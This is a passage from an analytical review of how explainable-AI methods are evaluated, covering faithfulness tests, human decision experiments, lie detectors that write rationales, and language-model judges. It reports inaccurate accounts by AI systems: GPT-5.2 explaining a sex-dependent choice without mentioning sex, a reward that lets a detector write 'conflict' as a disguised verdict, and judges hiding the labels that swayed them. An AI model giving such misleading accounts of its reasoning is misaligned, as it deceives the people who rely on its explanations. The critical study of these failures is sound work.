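A rise from 70% to 79% and a rise from 90% to 93% are both normalised gains of 30%. Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%, and the plain gain from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. General information about the task can't account for that difference, so the explanations seem to contain information specific to the model.

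Mayne and colleagues present the gain as a measure of faithfulness because a faithful explanation should help an observer predict related cases. This is reasonable, but an unfaithful explanation can also help an observer predict them. In Rudin's example, a rule that mentions race is fitted to a model that never uses race. The rule would get a good simulation score while misdescribing the model.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations included in the averages were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong when given the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it made the car swerve and hit the men again. Its explanation never mentioned sex, and someone who read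 only the explanation would have had no reason to doubt it. However, such cases don't seem to reflect a general tendency to hide bias. In judgements about income, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely when the two cases differed in education, but no more likely when they differed in sex or race.

Machines made all of these predictions, and Hong and Roth leave open how closely the results match how people would perform. A language model processes every word of a long explanation without fatigue, so the gains may be larger than a claims officer would get from the same text.

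### How often anyone checks

Most research on explanations includes no test with people. Suh and colleagues searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a title or abstract with a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their explanations on people. The true share must be higher, because the search would have missed studies that used other words, but Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would bring it to only 7%.

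Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model read 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences and answer fixed questions about each. According to its answers, 11% included user studies, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22. An earlier survey of 300 papers, cited by Suh and colleagues, found that one in five involved users. The estimates differ partly because the surveys covered different kinds of paper, but in both, a large majority of papers did not involve users.

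The tests that do exist are often weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many used students instead of the doctors or pilots who would use the system. One reason researchers gave for running no test at all was that their model was explainable by design. Suh and colleagues reject this reason even for models built with the help of experts, because designers can't know whether people have understood an explanation without asking them.

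People who use these methods in their work have similar trouble. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. To check correctness, 15 had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, 12 had used a quantitative measure and 4 had run a user study. Another 5 had not checked but assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. These 5 were treating plausibility as evidence of faithfulness, and people who compare explanations with expert knowledge can easily do the same.

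Moshkovitz and colleagues also heard from nine people who used only interpretable models, and left them out of those figures. None had used a quantitative measure of correctness. Some answered only that the model was inherently interpretable, while others described checks on whether the explanations made sense to experts. All nine said that the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Nine people are too few to represent the field, and Moshkovitz and colleagues consider it reasonable to rely on inherent interpretability, because such a model's explanation is faithful by construction. That is true of a complete list of weights, but not of a concept score that has the verdict hidden in it. Even a faithful explanation may not be understood, and three of the nine said that they, too, did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

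## Decision value: whether explanations help people decide correctly

To measure whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers randomly assign people to decide with or without it, then compare how well the two groups decide. Both groups should see the classifier's prediction. Otherwise, the result mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of seeing the prediction.

### Lai and Tan's experiment

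Lai and Tan ran such an experiment with the 320 hotel reviews on which their linear classifier was 87% accurate. They recruited 80 Mechanical Turk workers for each of nine conditions. Each worker practised on three reviews and then judged 20, so every review received five judgements per condition. Workers earned five cents a review, plus two cents for each correct answer.

In four conditions, participants did not see the machine's verdict. Those who saw only the review were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. Highlighting the ten most heavily weighted words helped slightly, whether in a single colour or as a heatmap, with darker shades for heavier weights. Showing two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive, made no significant difference. The small benefit of highlighting may have come from the practice reviews, one of which was a fake with many highlighted uses of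 "my". One participant reported looking for reviews with the most "My's" and "I's".

Accuracy rose much more when participants saw the verdict.

| Shown with the review | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Verdict | 61.9% |
| Verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Verdict and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Verdict and a statement that the machine is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Adding the heatmap to the verdict raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. Lai and Tan also measured compliance, the share of cases in which people followed the machine's verdict. Compliance was 78.7% with the heatmap and 73.4% in another group that saw the same number of highlighted words picked at random. Even the random highlights raised compliance significantly above its level with the verdict alone, so the accuracy gain is weaker evidence that the heatmap is meaningful than it first appears.

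### How much of the gain is compliance

Suppose people follow the machine at a constant rate c, whether it is right or wrong. They are correct when they follow a right verdict or reject a wrong one, so

accuracy = 0.87c + 0.13(1 − c) = 0.13 + 0.74c

For the heatmap group's compliance of 78.7%, this formula gives an accuracy of 71.2%, close to the 72.5% that Lai and Tan observed. People who could not tell when the machine was wrong would therefore have done almost as well if they had followed it equally often. The 61.9% accuracy with the verdict alone corresponds to a compliance of about 66%. The rise in compliance from 66% to 78.7% would then account for 9.3 of the 10.6 percentage points gained in accuracy.

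The published figures also reveal how often the heatmap group followed wrong verdicts. Following a right verdict adds equally to compliance and accuracy, so the difference between the two depends only on the wrong ones:

compliance − accuracy = 0.13 × (2 × share of wrong verdicts followed − 1)

The difference is 0.062, which means participants followed about 74% of the wrong verdicts, compared with about 79% of the right ones. Lai and Tan found that these rates differed significantly with the random highlights but not with the heatmap. The test was weak, because only about 210 of the 1,600 judgements in each condition involved a wrong verdict. The heatmap may have helped people catch a few errors, but it mostly made them agree with the machine.

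Following a classifier more often improves people's accuracy whenever the classifier is right more than half the time. If its accuracy is a, each extra point of compliance adds 2a − 1 points to people's accuracy, which is 0.74 for this classifier but only 0.2 for one that is 60% accurate. If the same heatmap raised compliance with the 60% accurate classifier by the same amount, people's accuracy would rise by about 2.5 points instead of 9.3. If the classifier were less than 50% accurate, people's accuracy would fall. An increase in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is meaningful unless researchers also report how often people followed right and wrong verdicts.

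Lai and Tan's experiments also illustrate this. They falsely told some participants that the machine was about 70%, 60% or 50% accurate, while leaving its verdicts unchanged. Even the group told 50% followed the machine more, and judged more accurately, than people who saw its verdicts without an accuracy figure. When Lai and Tan added that 50% means "correct 5 out of 10 times", compliance fell by about 10% and accuracy by about 7%. These participants reacted sensibly, since a machine that is right half the time is useless for this task, but they scored worse because the figure they were given was false.

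### What an explanation could add at best

A measured gain is easier to interpret if one knows how large it could have been. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, provide a way to estimate this. The researcher first specifies the possible truths (the claim is false or honest), the available actions (reject or pay), a score for each combination of truth and action, and how often the different cases occur. The framework then imagines an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how everything visible in a case relates to the truth and always takes the action with the highest expected score. This gives three quantities:

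best achievable gain = ideal score with the case's details − ideal score without them

gain beyond what people already know = ideal score with the details − ideal score with only people's unaided decisions

causal effect = people's score with the explanation − people's score without it

"Unaided" here means without the explanation, though people may still see the machine's verdict. In a hypothetical example, half of an insurer's disputed claims are false, and each correct decision scores 1. An ideal reasoner would average 0.5 without reading the claims, 0.8 after reading them, and 0.6 if it knew only what the claims officers had decided. The best achievable gain is therefore 0.3, of which 0.2 goes beyond what the officers already know. If a trial finds that an explanation raises the officers' average by 0.05, the explanation has delivered a quarter of that 0.2.

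The first quantity doesn't depend on the explanation, so a developer can estimate it before recruiting anyone. If only 2% of claims were false, paying all of them would be correct 98% of the time, and no explanation could raise accuracy by more than two percentage points. The developer would need a score that reflects the harm done by a missed fraud and by a false accusation. When the size of those harms is uncertain, Guo and colleagues recommend calculating the gain under many possible scores and reporting the lowest gain.

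They also prove that an explanation computed from the input and the verdict is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who has both. Call the review x, the verdict ŷ and the explanation z. A fixed procedure computes z from x and ŷ, so for any given review and verdict, only one explanation is possible. Seeing it can't change the ideal reasoner's beliefs:

P(deceptive | x, ŷ, z) = P(deceptive | x, ŷ)

The same beliefs lead to the same action and therefore the same expected score. The verdict is redundant too, because the classifier computed it from the review. Random highlights don't help either, because they add no information about the truth.

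An explanation of this kind can therefore help only people who fall short of the ideal reasoner. It might point them to information in the text they would have missed, or help them judge whether the verdict is right. It seems too harsh to say, as Guo and colleagues do, that offering explanations assumes people are irrational. The ideal reasoner knows how often each word occurs in genuine and fake reviews, and a traveller who doesn't is uninformed rather than irrational. A word's signed weight could supply some of that knowledge.

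Guo and colleagues also point out that people need some relevant knowledge to benefit from an explanation, unless it directly states how likely the verdict is to be right. A radiologist can check the highlighted part of a scan for a tumour, but a reader who sees "Chicago" highlighted has nothing to check it against. This may be why the heatmap did little to help people catch the machine's errors.

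The proof doesn't cover explanations that include outside evidence. If a written rationale contains the fact that the hotel has no record of the guest, even an ideal reasoner could learn something from it.

### What the framework finds in earlier experiments

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to Lai and Tan's data. The table shows how much adding each explanation to the verdict changed the share of correct judgements.

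| Explanation | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Two similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random highlights | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

They conclude that all three explanations reliably improved people's decisions. That is correct, but one of the three, the random highlights, was meaningless by design, and its effect was about 70% as large as the heatmap's. The causal effect shows whether an explanation helps but not why. Subtracting the random highlights' effect from the heatmap's leaves 0.03 for the heatmap's content, and even that may come from people following the machine more often. The heatmap group followed it 5.3 points more often than the random group, which by the formula would raise accuracy by about 0.04. Lai and Tan interpret this difference as a sign that people can extract useful information from the weights. Readers may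 instead find "my" and "Chicago" more convincing than randomly chosen words such as "the".

People who saw the verdict but no explanation made decisions that captured only about a fifth of the best achievable gain, which left plenty of room for improvement. An ideal reasoner who saw only the heatmap, or only the similar reviews, would have captured 40% to 50%. These estimates are less secure than the causal effects. The original dataset doesn't include the explanations that participants saw, so Guo and colleagues had to recreate them. They also had to group similar reviews, because every review is unique and a reasoner that treated each one separately could memorise its label. Different groupings could give different estimates.

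The framework is more informative about a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. The comparison group saw the AI system's verdict and its confidence, and the other groups also saw one of four types of explanation, including one written by experts. None of the explanations raised accuracy by more than 0.01. On the beer reviews, highlighting evidence for both possible answers lowered accuracy by 0.02, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.03. Guo and colleagues found that the explanations added almost no information about the answer beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, which makes sense because most people can tell whether a review is favourable. They argue that a small pilot without explanations would have predicted this result. This is plausible, but they made the calculation after the results were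 known.

Their third example concerns explanations of a neural network's internal activity. They trained two small language models, one on toxic comments and one on other comments. The task was to decide which kind of model had written a piece of text, with the help of descriptions of up to five sparse features. Showing one or two features had no effect, and showing three, four and five raised accuracy by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. An ideal reasoner could have achieved nearly all of the possible gain with three features. No people took part; a language model, Qwen3-14B, simulated the decisions and had also written the feature descriptions. The example shows how to apply the method to an audit but is not evidence that such descriptions help human auditors.

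### Teaching people the patterns first

If people can't use highlighted words because they don't know what the words indicate, teaching them beforehand might help. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tested this with the hotel reviews in three experiments, each with 480 participants and preregistered hypotheses. Some tutorials listed research findings, such as that genuine reviews include more about the room's layout. Others gave participants ten reviews to judge and, after each one, showed them the correct answer, the classifier's prediction and the highlighted words.

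In the first experiment, participants then judged 20 reviews without help from the machine. Accuracy was around 60% after every tutorial, but only two of the five, the list of findings and a set of randomly chosen examples, did significantly better than no training. People's opinions of the tutorials did not reliably indicate how much the tutorials improved accuracy. About 90% of those who received both the list and selected examples called the tutorial useful, more than for any other version, but they were not significantly more accurate than the untrained group.

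An earlier study with 16 graduate students suggests why the training had limited effects. Seven of the 12 who saw worked examples relied on memorised words or simple pattern matching. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". All 12 were confused about why the words indicated that a review was genuine or deceptive. Someone who has memorised "Chicago" without knowing the reason can't tell that the word means something different in a review of a New York hotel. The worked examples also gave no practice in catching the machine's mistakes, because it had classified all ten correctly.

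In the second experiment, everyone took the combined tutorial, and most also had help while judging the reviews. Highlighting words without showing whether they suggested a fake or a genuine review did not significantly improve on the tutorial alone. Accuracy rose to about 70% when words associated with fakes were highlighted in red and words associated with genuine reviews in green. Adding the machine's verdict, the list of findings and a statement of the machine's accuracy did not significantly improve accuracy further.

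Lai and colleagues see this as a way to help people while leaving the decision to them. But the colours may have revealed the machine's verdict. In one of their examples, seven of the ten highlighted words were red, three were green, and the verdict was "deceptive". A reader who goes with the more common colour is following the machine's verdict without being told what it is. Randomly coloured words would have been a useful control. More encouragingly, 26 of the 320 people who saw coloured highlighting were more accurate than the machine on their own 20 reviews, compared with 2 of 480 in the first experiment. With so few reviews per person, some of them may have been lucky to get reviews on which the machine did badly.

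The third experiment compared explanations from a linear classifier, which was 86.3% accurate, with explanations from BERT, a neural network for processing language, which was 90.9% accurate. Participants saw highlighted words but not the model's verdict. They judged most accurately with words from the linear classifier, less accurately with LIME's coloured approximation of BERT, and least accurately with BERT's attention weights, which don't show which verdict a word supports. Training the participants helped with all three kinds of explanation.

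This gives a new reason to prefer interpretable models, as Rudin does, because the less accurate model helped people make more correct decisions. The experiment doesn't establish why. The linear classifier's words may be easier to understand, or their colours may indicate its prediction more reliably. Even the best group was right only about 70% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all of either model's predictions.

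### When people do better than the machine

*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) reports that people with a machine's help were more accurate than the machine itself, which compliance can't explain. The 433 participants, 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists, rated the truthfulness of eight news items, first alone and then with ratings they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had actually written the ratings and deliberately made two of the eight wrong, so the "system" was 75% accurate.

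The crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%. Following every rating would have given 75%, so they must have combined the ratings with their own judgement. The journalists' accuracy did not change significantly, at 88% alone and 89% with help. The study may overstate how well people work with the ratings, because the researchers chose clearly true or clearly false items for the two wrong ratings to make the errors easier to notice. Participants also had a second chance to think about each item, which may have improved their accuracy.

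It is harder to tell how much the explanations contributed. One group saw only the ratings, another also saw highlighted claims and emotional language and a readability score, and a third saw a short written explanation. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the written explanations helped the crowdworkers most, bringing them close to the journalists. But the accuracy tests they report for the three versions compare crowdworkers with journalists, not the versions with each other. They found no significant difference between crowdworkers and journalists who saw written explanations, but only ten journalists saw that version, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

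People wrote these explanations using fact-checking websites such as Snopes, and there was no model whose reasoning they could describe. The explanations could include evidence that wasn't in the news item, so Guo and colleagues' proof doesn't cover them. If they helped, it may have been because of this evidence.

Schmitt and colleagues also report that written explanations led to overreliance, especially among crowdworkers. Crowdworkers and journalists both followed the wrong ratings less often than the right ones, but crowdworkers followed the wrong ones much more often than journalists did.

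*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, is more cautious. It finds that explanations made the system seem more useful and easier to understand but did not consistently improve performance. With written explanations, median accuracy was higher but results varied more from person to person. The paper appears to reanalyze the earlier data rather than replicate the study, because both papers report 600 recruits, 167 exclusions and several identical test statistics. People evidently want explanations, whether or not they decide better with them. Of the participants who saw only the ratings, 20.3% asked for some explanation of them, compared with 10.0% and 8.3% in the groups that received explanations.

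### When people overrule the machine

People can also lower accuracy by relying too little on a lie detector. In *How humans impair automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere collected 1,640 truthful and deceptive answers about people's plans and trained a program to tell them apart. Human judges then saw the program's output. Some could overrule it completely, while others could only adjust it within set limits.

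The program alone was 69% accurate at telling lies from honest answers. Accuracy fell to chance when judges could overrule it, and their input didn't help when they could make only limited adjustments. The judges' choices suggested truth bias, the tendency to assume that people are honest. If half the answers are lies, a judge who changes every "lie" verdict to "honest" will be right half the time.

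Plain accuracy counts each of these reversals of a correct accusation as a mistake, but they may be reasonable where accusations have serious consequences. Suppose a judge considers a false accusation nine times as bad as a missed lie. The judge should then accuse someone only if the probability of a lie is above 90%. If half the statements are lies and the program is 69% accurate on both lies and truths, a statement it labels a lie has a 69% probability of being one. The judge would be right to reject every accusation the program makes. An explanation that persuaded the judge to accept them would raise accuracy but make the decisions worse by the judge's own standard. Guo and colleagues' framework can handle this because the researcher chooses the score, although their reanalyses of existing experiments all use plain accuracy.

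A later study by Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found the same reluctance even when the AI system was confident. According to PsyPost, this reluctance may reflect the social consequences of falsely calling someone a liar. The task was hypothetical, and participants had no financial incentive to be accurate, so the study can't show how a claims officer with a fraud target would behave.

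### The wider record

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Guo and colleagues incorrectly describe the 370 effect sizes as 370 studies.

On average, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than the people or the AI system alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39). Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the first comparison but not the second, so the benefit of AI help over people alone may be smaller than it appears.

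The results depended largely on whether people or the AI system performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but adding people reduced performance by 0.54 when the AI system was better. One set of experiments shows this contrast clearly because it kept the design and the AI system's accuracy the same across different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
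|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. Someone who knows birds can see that the wing bars don't match, but few people know what a fake review looks like. This is part of the reason lie detection is a hard test for explanations.

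Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in how well people and AI performed together between experiments with explanations and those without. They suggest that researchers put less emphasis on explanations, which goes further than the evidence supports. The experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of explanations as random assignment does. An average close to zero could also result from opposite effects that cancel out, since an explanation that makes people more likely to follow the AI will help when the AI is accurate and hurt when it is poor. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other features, such as the type of AI system, but they had too few studies to check.

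They recommend more research on dividing the work so that the machine does only the parts it does better. For insurance claims, a program might look for inconsistencies between documents while an officer interviews the claimant. Only three of the experiments assigned parts of the task in advance. In those three, the combinations outperformed the better partner by 0.22 on average, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the advantage could easily be due to chance.

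## Whether a lie detector's written reasons match the evidence

Most of the explanations in these experiments were highlighted words or similar cases. In 2026, several groups built lie detectors that analyze a video, write their reasons in sentences and then give a verdict. One of them, ThinkDeception, justified a verdict of "deceptive" by citing brow movements it described as signs of stress, a smile it labeled fake because the lips moved but the cheeks didn't, and frequent glances away. Its explanation added that these signs conflicted with the speaker's words.

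A written rationale is grounded if the facts it states are present in the material judged. If a lie detector's rationale says that a speaker's brows moved, for example, an investigator can replay the clip to check. But a grounded rationale can still be wrong about what the movement meant, and the verdict may not have depended on the rationale.

### How the systems learn to give reasons

Video datasets of lies come with labels but no written reasons, so people who build these detectors have to supply the reasons. All three groups described here used language models to write most of them.

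In *ThinkDeception*, Song, Liang and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,000 pairs of videos and written reasoning from four existing collections. Software measured facial movements, the probabilities of eight emotions, pitch, rhythm and speaking rate. Qwen3-Omni-30B, a model that handles video and sound as well as text, turned these measurements into step-by-step reasoning, which professional psychologists reviewed and scored. The researchers then trained a smaller model to imitate the reasoning and improved it by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers for each clip and training favours those that earn the highest rewards.

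*DeceptionX* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed a similar plan with 2,320 videos. Models listed suspicious sights and sounds, reasoned from the list and merged everything into one account. Automatic filters and people then checked the results.

*DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the human checks in most detail. Qwen-Omni described the sound, and GPT-4o described the images and wrote the reasoning. After three rounds of practice to align their standards, two annotators corrected invented observations and faulty logic. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.73. GPT-4o then paraphrased the corrected text to produce more examples, which went through filters and a final human review.

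### Reasons that must reach a known answer

All three training schemes require or reward reasoning that ends in the correct label. The models that wrote the training reasons would often have predicted the wrong one. Qwen3-Omni-30B averaged 49% accuracy on the four collections in Song and colleagues' tests, and GPT-4o scored between 54% and 66% on three of them in Huang and colleagues' tests. The extracted measurements may have helped Qwen when it wrote the training reasons, but a model this weak probably could not have reached thousands of correct verdicts by itself. Either the model was given the label, or someone corrected or discarded the reasoning that led to the wrong one.

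A fluent model can write plausible reasons for either verdict. A simple control would be to have it write reasons for both verdicts on the same clip, then ask psychologists who don't know whether the speaker lied which set is right. If they couldn't tell, the reasons would contain no usable evidence of lying. None of the three groups reports this test in the body of its paper.

One of ThinkDeception's rewards makes the problem worse. It concerns whether the reasoning mentions a conflict between the speaker's words, face and voice.

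| True label | Earlier steps found a suspicious sign | Reward if the text mentions a conflict | Reward if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | No | +1 | −1 |
| Deceptive | Yes | +1 | 0 |
| Truthful | Yes or no | −1 | 0 |

The reward in this formula doesn't depend on whether the clip contains a conflict. The model gets the highest reward by mentioning one whenever the speaker is lying and never when the speaker is honest. The word "conflict" can therefore become a restatement of the verdict, much as a selected comma could encode the verdict in the rationale models, but a reader would take the word for evidence. Song and colleagues found that removing this reward lowered average accuracy from 73.8% to 70.9% but raised accuracy from 69.4% to 71.1% on Box of Lies, a game-show collection they kept out of training.

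Two other rewards do depend on the detector's observations. A small judge model answers yes or no to whether the detector's description of the face matches the software's measurements, and does the same separately for the voice. This discourages the detector from inventing a smile. But the judge receives the measurements rather than the video, so if the software misreads a face, training rewards the detector for repeating the mistake.

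Even perfect agreement with the measurements would show only that the detector described the face and voice correctly. It would not show that those signs indicate lying, for which the evidence is weak, or that they led to the verdict. Learning to describe clips accurately does seem to help the detector, since average accuracy fell to 69.3% without these two rewards. To test whether a particular verdict depends on the stated reasons, the researchers could change "frequent glances away" to "steady gaze" in the written steps and let the model finish. If such edits never changed the verdict, it would not depend on the written observations.

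### Who judged the finished reasons

The three papers evaluate the systems' own reasons in very different ways.

| System | Judge | Items | Result | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkDeception | A language model and human experts | Not stated in the main text | 3.65 on a scale from 1 to 5 | Not stated in the main text |
| DeceptionX | A program that measures similarity of meaning | Test clips from three collections | 78.6 to 80.3 out of 100 | Does not apply |
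| DecepGPT | GPT-4o | Not stated | 6.96, with no maximum stated | Does not apply |
| DecepGPT | People | 100 reports | A chart of error types | Not stated |

Song and colleagues describe the experts' reviews as blind but report only one average for each system, which combines the experts' scores with the machine's, so readers can't separate the two. The average rose from 2.85 to 3.27 after ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format and the correct verdict. The reasoning may have improved along with the verdicts, or the judges may have given higher marks to reasoning that reached the right answer.

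Zhang and colleagues measure how closely the evidence in a rationale resembles the reference evidence, most of it written by models. They also rewarded this kind of similarity in training, so a high score is unsurprising. Programs that measure similarity of meaning can also give high scores to opposites, such as "he avoided eye contact" and "he kept eye contact". The score was 80.3 on a collection where the system's verdicts were 70.1% accurate and 78.7 on another where they were only 60.6% accurate, so it hardly varied with accuracy. The system could evidently produce the expected observations without reliably telling who was lying.

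GPT-4o scored how closely each DecepGPT report matched a reference that GPT-4o had helped write. Huang and colleagues interpret the high score as a sign that the reasoning rests on forensic evidence, but the score doesn't check the reports against the video. Their human audit is better evidence because people compared the reports with the original clips. The auditors classified each observation as correct, wrong in some detail or absent from the clip, and the reasoning as correct, dependent on a false observation, incoherent or limited to one kind of cue. Huang and colleagues give the results only in a chart and don't say how many people audited each report. The kappa of 0.73 applies to the training reasons, not to this audit. Because the audit covered 100 reports, the margin of error for any category is up to 10 percentage points either way.

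The verdicts themselves are sometimes poor. Huang and colleagues also built a collection of clips from the television show *To Tell the Truth*, in which two of every three contestants pretend to be someone they aren't. Calling every contestant deceptive would be right 67% of the time, but DecepGPT averaged 62.6% when the researchers trained and tested it on clips from the same country.

### Language models as judges

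Language models are cheap to use as judges, but a well-written reason can sway them even when it is wrong. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw no justification, but only 29.7% when the same answers came with a short one. Plausible explanations also led judges to accept 36% to 39% of the answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect".

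The judges also rejected fewer of the right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. To find out whether they had become better at the task or merely more lenient, Cai and colleagues calculated two quantities:

discrimination = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

strictness = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Using the average rates above, discrimination rises slightly, from 0.54 to 0.61, and strictness falls sharply, from −0.46 to −0.84. In the full analysis, only the fall in strictness was clearly larger than chance would produce. Explanations with no specific content made the judges slightly stricter, so the leniency seems to come from explanations appearing to support the answer. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not become more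 lenient towards wrong answers in the main test.

These judges assessed answers about pictures rather than reasons for calling someone a liar, so the results don't show how far off ThinkDeception's score of 3.65 is. They do suggest that a judge of this kind would often accept a fluent rationale for a wrong verdict.

Irrelevant labels can influence judges too. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked language models to rank two summaries of a document and explain the ranking. One summary came from a language model and the other from an older extraction program. The researchers kept the texts the same but hid, showed or swapped the source labels, or replaced them with meaningless badges. The rankings and explanations shifted towards the labels. In a similar experiment, *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that judges favoured answers labelled "New" and rarely mentioned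 the label in their explanations. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges acknowledged such cues less often when assessing creative writing than when assessing factual answers. A judge's explanation of its score is therefore a poor check on the score.

Tapwal and colleagues found that judges were much more stable when they first wrote notes with quotations on each criterion and then had to score from those notes without changing them. For a lie detector, the judge could record which observations are visible in the clip before it sees the verdict or the true label.

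### False observations and false interpretations

A single quality score combines two kinds of error. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, separated them in a study of programs that decide whether memes are harmful and explain why. They first split each rationale into simple factual statements about the image, and a vision model checked each one:

visual evidence score = statements the image supports / all statements checked

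The other score concerns interpretation:

safety attribution score = 1 − ⅓ × (over-flagging + under-flagging + mis-attribution)

Over-flagging is the rate at which rationales describe harmless memes as harmful, and under-flagging is the rate at which they describe harmful memes as harmless. Mis-attribution means correctly calling a meme harmful but naming the wrong target or type of harm. In one false observation, a program misidentified a bottle of bleach as cough drops and classified a meme that presented bleach as medicine for the coronavirus as harmless.

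The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on Harm-C, a set of memes about COVID-19. All figures are out of 100.

| Method | Accuracy | Visual evidence | Safety attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reasoning | 66.4 | 73.3 | 80.7 |
| U-CoT+ | 72.0 | 63.9 | 84.8 |
| Training that rewards grounding | 78.0 | 94.5 | 82.7 |

U-CoT+ turns a meme into a text description and then reasons from that description. It gave more correct verdicts than direct reasoning, but more than a third of its statements about the images were unsupported. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have thought the explanations had improved too.

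The last row is the method Wang and colleagues propose. It shows that accuracy and grounding can rise together, but its training rewarded the same kind of fact check that later measured success. Models did all the scoring, and the paper reports no human check. The attribution scores are also hard to compare between methods. Wang and colleagues calculated them only for rationales without false visual statements, so each method's score comes from a different set of memes.

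Both errors occur in lie detection. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a video model described a courtroom speaker as calm, with "minimal hand gestures", but human annotators had recorded complex movements of both hands, raised eyebrows and repeated nods. Models like this often examine only a few frames, so they can easily miss a brief facial movement. DecepGPT samples eight frames per clip, or about one every half second for a typical 3.65-second clip from *To Tell the Truth*.

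An example of a false interpretation comes from MU3D, a collection of videos in which people tell the truth or lie about someone they like or dislike. One speaker said he had stopped seeing a former friend because of "that whole reason". A model correctly noted that the phrase was vague and concluded that he was hiding something, but he was telling the truth.

Checking interpretations is harder for lies than for memes. The meme datasets include human labels for the target or type of harm, which a program can compare with the rationale. Video datasets of lies have labels for who lied, but not for what a facial expression, such as a raised eyebrow, meant.

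### The cues that language models cite

*Hidden in Plain Sight* also examined which cues three language models cited when judging transcripts and hotel reviews. The researchers searched the models' written reasons for certain words and counted how often the verdict was right when each cue appeared. The main cues were specific detail, vagueness, filler words such as "um", and attempts at justification.

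How often Llama 3.1 was right when it cited a cue depended heavily on the setting. When it mentioned detail, its verdict was right in 86% of 29 courtroom cases, 65% of 1,091 hotel reviews and 58% of 52 MU3D videos. It mentioned vagueness in 16 MU3D cases and called every one deceptive, although 11 of the speakers were honest. It also treated warm praise of a friend as a sign of insincerity. These counts show what the model writes about but don't establish what determines its verdicts. The written reasons could not have influenced the verdict because the model gave the verdict first.

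Asking for reasons also made the models less accurate on the courtroom transcripts. The figures are averages of three runs in which the models first saw a few labelled examples.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict, then reasons | Reasons, then verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 68.9% | 65.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 2 | 69.6% | 68.2% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 69.6% | Not reported |

With only 121 clips, each drop in the middle column is just two to four clips and could be chance. The drop is much larger when the reasons come first, about 13 clips for each model. ThinkDeception, DeceptionX and DecepGPT also write their reasons first, but their builders trained them to do so, while the older models tested here had no such training.

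The researchers preferred to put the verdict before the reasons, partly for accuracy and partly because the reasons were then easier to interpret. Reasons written before the verdict often cited both signs of honesty and signs of lying, which made it hard to tell which cue had determined the verdict. But these mixed reasons may be more useful to someone accused of lying, because they show that the statement also contained signs of honesty.

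## How misleading explanations win trust

An explanation is misleading if it leads its reader to believe something false about the model, the case or the system's reliability. A lie detector that cites a gesture the speaker never made will mislead anyone who believes it, but an explanation can also mislead when every statement in it is true.

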